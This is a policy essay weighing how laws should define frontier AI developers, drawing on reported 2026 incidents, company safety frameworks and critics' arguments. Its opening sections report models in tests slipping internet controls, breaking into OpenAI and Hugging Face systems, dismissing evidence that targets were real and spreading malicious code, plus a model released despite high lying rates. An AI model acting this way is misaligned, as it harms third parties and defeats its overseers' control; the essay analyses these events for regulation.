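OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of several models' hacking abilities in July. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face in search of solutions to their test problems. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, so a law that applied only on release would not have covered it.

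After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found three similar incidents, and later a fourth. Anthropic reported that all four took place in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they attacked real organisations' systems. One of the models uploaded malicious code to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

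The companies' accounts contain plenty of evidence of careless testing. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed a model using the internet without permission, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI had software that checked models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

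Carelessness only partly explains the incidents. Anthropic first called its incidents closer to operational failures, but withdrew that description after a fuller investigation. It concluded that its models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic recreated part of the situation in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The company warns that simulation results may not carry over to the real world, but the difference suggests that the risk depends on training as well as the test environment. It also depends on ability, since a much weaker model with the same accidental internet connection probably could not have broken into anything.

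The incidents are therefore good evidence for safety duties that start before release and cover both the model and its testing conditions. They are weaker evidence for placing those duties only on the largest developers. An outside company built Anthropic's test environments, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Developers can set conditions for their testers by contract, as Anthropic now does, but a duty on anyone who runs a highly capable model without its usual safeguards would cover testers directly.

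OpenAI also expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A university or start-up could then download one and make the same mistakes without having trained a model.

Existing laws for frontier developers would have covered only part of this. California's class is well timed because it applies from training onward and covers internal use, but the EU's rules may not cover a model built purely for research.

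The reporting rules leave a bigger gap. The law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that most of SB 53's reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported anything on that scale. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developers. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so its incidents probably would not qualify. OpenAI's case is less clear. Its models communicated through channels they were not allowed to use, but breaking through a control is not always deception. Supporters can use the incidents to argue for a law that applies before release, but the state laws they have won might not require a developer to report similar incidents in the future.

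### What only the developer knows and can change

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models only on 20 July, after an internal alert, and then told Hugging Face. Hugging Face could see the attack, but OpenAI had the records that explained it.

Anthropic's incidents took longer to discover. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. That review missed the earliest incident, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further cases of similar severity. No regulator or customer could have done that search without the company's help.

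These events support the argument that rules should apply to the developer because it has information nobody else has. They also show that a developer can have this information without knowing what it means. PBS quotes Anthropic as saying that companies test models before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". A law that only required developers to disclose what they knew would have produced no disclosure from Anthropic before July, so a useful law would also have to require developers to investigate.

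The developer can also change the model itself. After the July breach, OpenAI isolated the research model's parameters, delayed some training runs and began training models to stop safely when a task was impossible. A customer who buys access through a programming interface can add instructions or filters, but cannot retrain the model. For an open-weight model, the developer's advantage lasts only until release, after which anyone can modify a copy and the developer cannot recall the copies already released. The case for duties before release is therefore particularly strong for open-weight models, and the case for continuing duties is weaker.

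This applies to companies of any size, since even a start-up with ten employees is the only organisation that can inspect its training records or retrain its model before release. The EU's rules partly reflect this by requiring most providers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documents for the authorities. Size does affect how much a law can reasonably demand, because a large company can afford to search hundreds of millions of records and a small one might not be able to. But to justify heavier duties for a small class of developers, supporters also have to show that those developers' models are more dangerous.

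### Sparing everyone else

Supporters often present the narrowness of the class as an advantage. Akerman estimates that Illinois's law covers perhaps a dozen companies, and says it exempts start-ups, businesses that deploy AI and their customers. Anthropic praised SB 53 for exempting smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models. In its proposal for a federal law, Anthropic also asked for requirements that would apply only to established frontier developers.

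The case for a separate class is about how far duties should extend. It depends on the assumptions that some duties are justified and that a company's size is a reasonable guide to the danger of its models. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the second assumption might not always hold, and Anthropic said there was "always a risk that some powerful models may not be covered".

The companies that support these laws also have commercial reasons to do so. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, so the law would add relatively little to their costs and would bind any competitor that did less. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while stricter versions failed. A company's support for a law is therefore weak evidence that the law is demanding enough, though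 it is better evidence that the duties are manageable, at least for a company of that size.

Anthropic's other argument for SB 53 is in tension with the exemptions. The company said that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that a shared legal minimum would create "a level playing field". After the Illinois legislature voted on its bill, an Anthropic official similarly described it as a baseline for "every leading AI developer".

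If competition is the problem, the class should include every company that competes at the frontier, whatever its revenue. A start-up with an outstanding model and few customers can put far more pressure on OpenAI than a large company with a mediocre model. This argument favours defining the class by how capable a developer's models are, and it is the best reason for treating frontier developers differently from others. But some competitors are Chinese companies, which American states can regulate only to the extent that they do business in those states.

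### Whether companies keep their voluntary commitments

Anderljung and colleagues considered self-regulation an important first step but probably not enough. California's legislators reached the same conclusion about safety reporting. In the findings of SB 53, which the dataset *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces, they acknowledged that major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. Several groups of researchers have since measured what companies promised, whether they did it and how the promises changed.

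Some companies have not kept even the basic promise to publish a safety framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies made that commitment at the Seoul summit and four joined later, but only twelve have published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly known as Zhipu, had not published a framework two years after signing at Seoul.

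*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed 16 companies against eight earlier commitments, which companies made to the Biden administration from July 2023 onwards. It used public evidence to score each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. On protecting model parameters from theft, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

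These figures probably understate what companies did. A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no public evidence by the end of 2024, even if it had acted privately. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some of the eleven companies that scored zero for security largely don't develop models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. The study is therefore better evidence for requiring disclosure than for the view that frontier developers are less reliable than other AI companies.

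A company can also keep its promises easily if they are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have broken a commitment. Low scores are not surprising in a new field, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that most could do considerably better with methods the industry already uses.

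The study measured only what companies wrote, and there is less evidence about what they did. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper that recommends outside checks, notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, has collected specific allegations. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI set a rule against deploying models that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test, then a week later released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model.

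Gallagher also alleges that OpenAI released a model with strong hacking abilities without all the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Both disputes are about how to read a document the company itself wrote, and no independent party had the authority to settle them before release.

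Companies can also change their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, what the commitment covered, how firmly it bound the company or what would follow from a bad test result. About 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of material changes, someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would not learn both which commitment had changed and in which direction. The share fell to 30% on a more lenient test that gave companies credit for mentioning the commitment or its general type. Companies were more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%).

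A language model did the first round of coding and Zhu reviewed about a third of the results one by one, but nobody else coded the documents independently. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the direction. A weaker commitment may also be a sensible correction to a rule that did not work. Outsiders often can't tell whether it is, because the company has not pointed out the change.

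AI companies' promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous are the clearest example of commitments giving way to competition. Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and gave none better than a C+. The institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these promises. Anthropic did so in February 2026, five months after warning that competition could have this effect. Gallagher quotes its chief scientist as saying that it could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the whole industry to slow down and asking the US government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's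 Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*).

SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge, although it was already in force, because the law lets companies decide what to promise. Anthropic had also written a separate, less detailed framework to comply with SB 53, according to Gallagher, so its more demanding policy remained voluntary. A legal class makes it possible to bind all the main competitors at once, but it relieves the pressure to weaken commitments only if the law sets a minimum that none of them can lower. Zhu proposes a smaller improvement, requiring companies to list every change to their commitments. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of revisions to its voluntary policy.

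## The case against a separate class

Some critics of a separate class for frontier developers think it regulates too much, some too little, and some the wrong thing. Several would keep some kind of class and object only to existing laws or to bills before Congress.

### Punishing misuse instead of regulating models

The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, has argued for years that governments should not regulate model development. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that no single law governs how companies build computers, although anyone who commits a crime with a computer is liable for it. The law likewise punishes a person who attacks somebody with a hammer, but doesn't tell manufacturers how to make hammers. Legislators also regulated the websites and browsers that people use rather than the basic protocols that carry data across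 the internet.

Perault's position is narrower than use-based regulation, which gives duties to everyone who supplies or uses AI for a listed purpose, such as hiring, before anything has gone wrong. He mainly wants governments to enforce laws against bad conduct, such as fraud and discrimination, which apply whatever tool the offender used. He would spend money on training prosecutors to handle AI cases. He argues that rules based on the mathematics of training do nothing to fraudsters and make it harder for start-ups to build models.

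a16z also argues, in the podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated*, that uncertainty about regulation already discourages open-weight releases and pushes researchers towards Chinese models. Much of the industry shares its concern about open weights. According to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on them in July 2026, which OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign.

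The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, replies that the FRONTIER Act in practice burdens closed labs and leaves open models alone. This understates the bill's effect on open models, because its compute threshold applies to open and closed models alike. His more persuasive argument is that no law can both protect the public from catastrophic risks and let anyone publish any open model, whatever it can do.

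The comparison with a hammer favours the case against a separate class because everybody knows what a hammer can do, which is less true of a frontier model. Governments do regulate the design and testing of cars, aircraft and drugs, and *Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants similar rules for AI. Conduct laws work best when the authorities can find the offender and the damage is small enough to compensate, so they suit most cases of fraud better than a biological attack.

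The incidents of 2026 raise a different problem, because nobody at OpenAI told its models to break into Hugging Face. Zephyr Teachout, a legal expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times, objects that many people treat the company's lack of intent as settling the question of responsibility. If courts agree with her, existing law already gives developers a strong reason to test carefully, but if they don't, conduct law has a gap that frontier laws could help fill.

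### Do use-based rules cover fewer companies?

Defenders of a frontier class often reply that use-based rules cover far more companies. A reader commenting on a May 2024 post at Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter, called the EU's use-based approach "ridiculously over-broad" and preferred using a compute threshold to identify frontier laboratories.

The EU's high-risk rules cover a firm with ten employees that sells software for sorting CVs, however small its model. Illinois's frontier law, by Akerman's estimate, covers perhaps a dozen companies. Europe surely has more suppliers of recruitment software than that, and recruitment is only one of the high-risk uses, which also include credit scoring. A legislator who mainly wants to spare small companies should therefore prefer a frontier class to rules like the EU's. The field in which a system is used may also be a poor guide to its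 danger. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, notes that work in insurance or hiring ranges from deciding somebody's claim to converting scanned pages into text.

The reply is much weaker against Perault, because the laws he wants to enforce already apply to every company. Hyperdimensional made the same distinction between use and conduct. The reader agreed that conduct rules would be better but thought them irrelevant, because a ban on fraud doesn't help a government decide which laboratories to watch.

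The burden also depends on what a law requires, as well as how many companies it covers. A simple duty on a thousand firms could do less damage than a licensing system for ten. The newsletter's writer worried most about licensing, fearing that requiring official approval above a compute threshold could create a central planning agency. None of the three state laws requires approval before release.

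Opponents on this side don't reject every class. The newsletter's writer accepted the reporting rule in Biden's order as a temporary measure. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* would have Congress consider making developers of base models disclose:

- who built the model and when they released it;
- the period that its training data covers;
- its intended uses, languages, and types of input and output;
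- its terms of service or licence.

This is close to what California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish. The firm would exempt "less powerful models", so it too needs a threshold for which models are covered. It disagrees with the state laws mainly over what to require above that threshold, such as safety frameworks and audits.

The firm wants Congress to regulate model development and leave harmful uses to the states. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a problem with the same division in the June federal draft. Companies keep changing models after release through updates and fine-tuning, and most consumer AI products run on a frontier model. When one of those products harms someone, it may be hard to tell whether the fault was in how the model was developed or in how it was used.

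### Harms that do not need a frontier model

Other critics want more AI regulation but think a frontier class directs it at the wrong harms. The dispute goes back to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Future Shock*, an article on AI governance, describes a reply that the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published two days later. They said the letter ignored harms that were already happening, including worker exploitation, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

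The laws that followed are open to this objection, because discrimination, surveillance and most fraud fall outside "catastrophic risk" as the states define it. Anthropic's own federal bill, which it began to circulate in the autumn of 2026, is narrower still. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control, and only if more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, were foreseeable and imminent. The American Action Forum observes that the June federal draft also does little to address children's safety, privacy and intellectual property.

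Maldonado answers that these harms belong in a separate layer of law. Colorado, Illinois and California already have rules on discrimination or automated decisions that depend on how a company uses a system. She would keep frontier laws for exceptional dangers so that the category does not become a catch-all. This separation also makes practical sense, because adding discrimination to SB 53's list of risks would not help a job applicant unfairly rejected by a small model, whose developer would still be outside the class.

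That answers the complaint about scope, but not the complaint that a separate class draws attention away from everyday harms, which is harder to test. The EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act gives it some support, because it delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring but left the timetable for the most advanced models unchanged. But the same amendment banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, so legislators had not lost interest in everyday harms. The delay may have more to do with how many businesses the high-risk rules affect.

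A frontier law could displace other protections more directly through preemption. If Congress traded a narrow frontier law for a broad ban on state AI rules, people could lose safeguards against harms that the federal law did not cover. The June draft is meant to avoid this by leaving consumer protection and general laws to the states. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defends the company's own draft in similar terms. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he says states would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability, and promises to revise the wording on preemption.

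Most people who make this objection could accept a frontier law that left other protections in place. Gebru and her colleagues themselves wanted companies that build large AI systems to document their training data and model design. These duties would fall on developers, but they would help artists, workers and the public more than people worried about biological weapons.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

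Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing down, "We Must Pace the Frontier", also called for outside evaluators inside each company and for regulation of every American frontier developer. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, replied that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that insisting on their preferred rules first would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the officials who regulate it.

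Vice-President JD Vance called AI companies' requests for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The Los Angeles Times columnist, who supports regulation, is also suspicious and thinks that AI companies welcome rules only when they have designed them.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how rules could protect incumbents. An audit is largely a fixed cost, which a big company can absorb much more easily than a start-up. Liability grows with the damage a product does, so it would cost the biggest companies most. Amodei did not call for it in his essay. The article also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a new trunk carrier. That board decided who could enter the market, and no state has taken such power over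 the AI market.

Sacks and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also question the independence of METR, an evaluation group that Amodei favours. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine objects that some of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Even honest auditors could become a barrier if there were too few. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* compares them to bridge inspectors who need nine months to keep an appointment, so that the shortage has the effect of a ban. Because of this risk, the FRONTIER Act would have a federal watchdog study the auditor market every year.

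One reply is that the duties fall on the incumbents, not on their small rivals. Under the FRONTIER Act, only very large frontier developers would need a licensed auditor to judge their precautions. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier models before release, with exemptions for start-ups and academic systems. A start-up exempt from an audit that its largest competitor must pay for has an advantage, at least until it grows.

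Sacks argues that the exemptions won't last. In October he warned that Anthropic's draft set its threshold at 10^25 operations and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A compute threshold on its own might well do that as training gets cheaper. But under the framework behind the draft, besides training a very large model, a company would need annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Few start-ups would meet either financial condition, although a well-funded challenger to Anthropic could.

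Some of the sharpest criticism of Anthropic's draft came from people who want stricter rules. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi found that the draft overrode more state law than the FRONTIER Act and had weaker enforcement. He concluded that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. Charlie Bullock, whom he quotes, thought the bill fairly reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency powers and on the regulator's ability to write new rules. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

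Sacks and thezvi both suspect self-interest, but they expect it to produce opposite laws. A company that wanted to crush its rivals with regulation would be unlikely to ask for weak enforcement and a high bar for intervention. The draft looks more like the work of a company that wants one national law it can accept. Legislators also made the state bills lighter before passing them, which fits this reading. If capture mostly takes this form, abolishing the class would only make it easier for the largest companies to get what they wanted. The remedy would be a stronger law and more independent auditors.

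Sacks said in October that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if Congress limited them to true frontier companies, so he does not oppose every separate class. He prefers product liability, which is also compatible with a frontier law as long as following the law does not protect a company from being sued.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that policy should centre on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They contrast this with "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models.

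Critics' main objection to limiting who can build capable models is that the limits would be hard to maintain. Knowledge of how to train such models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever more intrusive controls to keep the technology in a few hands. A country that had relied on those controls would be unprepared when they failed. Kapoor and Narayanan develop this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Someone making a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders from synthetic biology companies and track dangerous materials, and these measures work whether the attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook. In cybersecurity, free tools have for years been better than people at finding certain flaws, and defenders use them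 routinely.

They also argue, on grounds of political legitimacy, that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude, and there is no record of similar events to check them against. They therefore favour policies that would help whether or not the worst predictions came true.

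Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026, when they founded a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They want a broad set of defences, and call resilience the most neglected of them. A paper published by RAND (2026), an American research institute, proposes making resilience the central goal of AI policy. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains that too little preparation happens because a few organisations bear its cost while everyone benefits a little.

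That explanation also points to the weakness of resilience as a substitute for regulating developers, which is that nobody is obviously in charge of it. A duty on OpenAI to report an incident within 72 hours is a modest measure, but it is clear who has to comply. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience requires new legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government is not good at this. The word has also become vague. More than 50 experts gave their views for ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* and could not fully agree on a definition.

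Defenders may also have too little time to prepare. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying, argued that AI is unusual because even developers do not know which dangerous abilities will emerge. Defenders can't prepare for an attack that nobody has imagined. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time, but they expect open-weight models to catch up within months. That is long enough to fix known flaws in a browser, but probably too short to modernise every hospital's computers.

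The 2026 incidents also weaken one of the reassurances in the original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor expected organisations to trust an AI system with important work only after it had behaved well in less critical settings. If a robot tried to steal paperclips, for example, they expected its makers to shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did their damage in a less critical setting, during tests, because the tests were not properly cut off from the real world. Better defences on the victims' side would have helped, but so would better rules for testing, which only developers and their contractors can follow.

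Resilience policies and a frontier law are compatible. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists policies that would help under any future, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which make up most of SB 53. The later essay also includes auditing as common ground. Rishi Bommasani, one of STABL's founders, was also a lead writer of the California report that recommended "trust but verify".

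The conflict begins when a regulator can keep a model off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan ask for stronger justification when a measure is based on predicted harm, restricts companies that did not themselves cause the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. If enacted by ordinary statute, the British committee's proposal to let a regulator block releases would not bypass democratic procedure, but it would still need strong justification on the other two grounds.

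### Banning superintelligence

Supporters of a ban argue that a frontier law is too weak because it lets companies continue a project that should be illegal. SB 53 would not stop a company from training a superintelligent model, as long as it published a framework, followed it and filed its reports.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an alternative, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would permanently prohibit any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved.

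Some employees of AI companies support Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said that the present course would most likely end in an "existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders's office cited the summer's break-ins and said that the companies had talked of pausing if AI became too dangerous but had done nothing meaningful about it.

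Courts would have trouble applying the definition. Models already outperform most people at many tasks, and the bill also covers systems that somebody could "easily" modify to reach the human level. Kapoor and colleagues describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work, such as original research. A model could therefore count as superintelligent on one set of tasks and fall well short on another. Alex Sobel's British bill, which defines superintelligence by the damage it could do, leaves developers with a similar uncertainty, but under his bill those who guess wrong could go to prison.

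The other common objection is that a ban would be hard to enforce abroad. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Sanders and Casar would pursue treaties and export controls, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls of this kind to fail as training becomes cheaper. Supporters of a ban can answer that this is a reason to act soon, while only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

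A ban would still require a frontier class. The pause applies to "advanced" AI, and the new agency would monitor "frontier AI systems" throughout their life, so somebody would have to decide which systems qualify. Inspectors could start with New York's list of large frontier developers to find the companies most likely to build superintelligence.

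## Should the trigger be the model or the company?

Under the EU's AI Act and the three American state laws, a company has duties because it trained or provided a model above a certain size. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan think legislators should make the company the trigger instead. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they propose covering developers that spend very large sums on AI research and regulating their risky activities as a whole.

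### The case for starting with the company

The first objection to a model trigger is that it makes the whole law depend on technical definitions that soon go out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it was almost certainly below the threshold in SB 1047, the California bill Governor Newsom vetoed that month.

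Counting compute also raises questions. If a training run crashes and the developer restarts it from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice? If a covered model produces a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a second model below the threshold, does the law cover the second model? Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have many possible answers. States could choose different ones, and developers would have a reason to exploit the gaps.

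A law could instead use dangerous abilities as the trigger, but there is no agreed way to measure them yet, and they may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. Developers would also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under regulation.

Their more original argument is that some of the risk does not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an algorithmic secret, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal committee that was meant to prevent such failures. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, checking each model alone could miss the danger of combining a highly capable agent that knows nothing sensitive about biology with a much weaker model trained on dangerous biological data.

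Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. American regulators approve medicines one by one, because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous. But a bank's mismanagement can make its products unsafe overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A developer that runs a model for millions of users is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer, because it has to keep defending the model against new attacks.

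Regulating the company would also simplify reporting. Developers constantly update, combine and fine-tune models, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to define "new". Under the Carnegie proposal, a developer would instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found, and whenever it made a decision likely to increase abilities or risks substantially. California already requires regular reports on the risks of internal use.

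Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for example, covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect this figure to need less revision than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. A developer might try to split its spending among several subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already disregard such divisions in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. The attempt would also be easy to spot, because there are so few companies at the frontier.

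### The case for starting with the model

The danger that AI might help someone build a weapon comes from the model, not the company's budget. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) wrote that the special problems of advanced models come from the models themselves, "not their creators". They were commenting, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, on an early version of the report that Newsom commissioned. They preferred a threshold based on compute, combined with other measures, to any test of the developer's size. Compute is hard to disguise, and most developers are far enough from the threshold to know whether a law applies to them.

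A rich company with a weak model poses little of the danger that frontier laws address. Apple probably spends more than $1 billion a year on AI, but in January 2026 it agreed to base its models on Google's Gemini. A trigger based on a company's AI spending might give Apple the same duties as Google, even though Google built the more capable model.

Bommasani and colleagues advised California against general tests of company size. Such tests could miss Anthropic and OpenAI, which were small by conventional measures such as staff numbers, and could cover a huge company from another industry that was only trying AI out. The second problem is much less serious for the Carnegie proposal, which counts only spending on general-purpose AI.

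The advisers' other example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is harder to answer because it built a very influential model with few resources. But compute thresholds have the same problem. DeepSeek's V3 model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D formula, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek is therefore evidence against relying on any measure of resources, whether a law applies it to the model or to the company.

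Open-weight models are a bigger difficulty for company-based rules. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, support regulating developers as organisations, but only as a foundation for other measures, partly because it does little about open weights or about development spread across many groups. They also warn that licensing could favour established companies and that internal safety rules could become paperwork. The comparison with banks also fails here. An open-weight model is more like a drug that has left the factory, because once people have downloaded it, its developer's later conduct hardly affects what they do with it.

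Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if companies well behind the frontier could build highly dangerous models. They think the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks that needed their own rules. They admit they have no very good answer for the other companies, though they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

Much of the argument for regulating the company concerns what a developer should have to do, which is separate from how the law selects it. A statute can cover any company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations and then regulate its security, staff vetting and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this combination a sensible intermediate step. The drawbacks of measuring compute would remain, but mainly for developers near the threshold, because a company that has passed 10^26 several times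 over is covered however regulators count crashed training runs.

### Compute to enter, revenue to sort

The state laws use both compute and revenue. Compute determines whether a developer is in the class, and revenue determines its tier. Compute is a rough guide to whether the model could be dangerous, and revenue to whether the company can afford lawyers, auditors and a safety department.

A developer must pass the compute test first, so revenue alone cannot bring a supermarket chain or a bank into the class. This removes the main objection to company-based triggers. However, the revenue test can still leave a company that has a dangerous model and few sales with light duties.

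The investment firm a16z has made the fullest case for using revenue as the trigger. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that the alternatives would burden start-ups, in which their firm invests. Training cost, for instance, is hard to assign when companies build on each other's work. They describe a small model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on the outputs of DeepSeek's own larger model. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000, but the total would be closer to $1 billion if it included all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research. Depending on which costs are counted, the model could be far below a $100 million threshold or at about ten times that amount.

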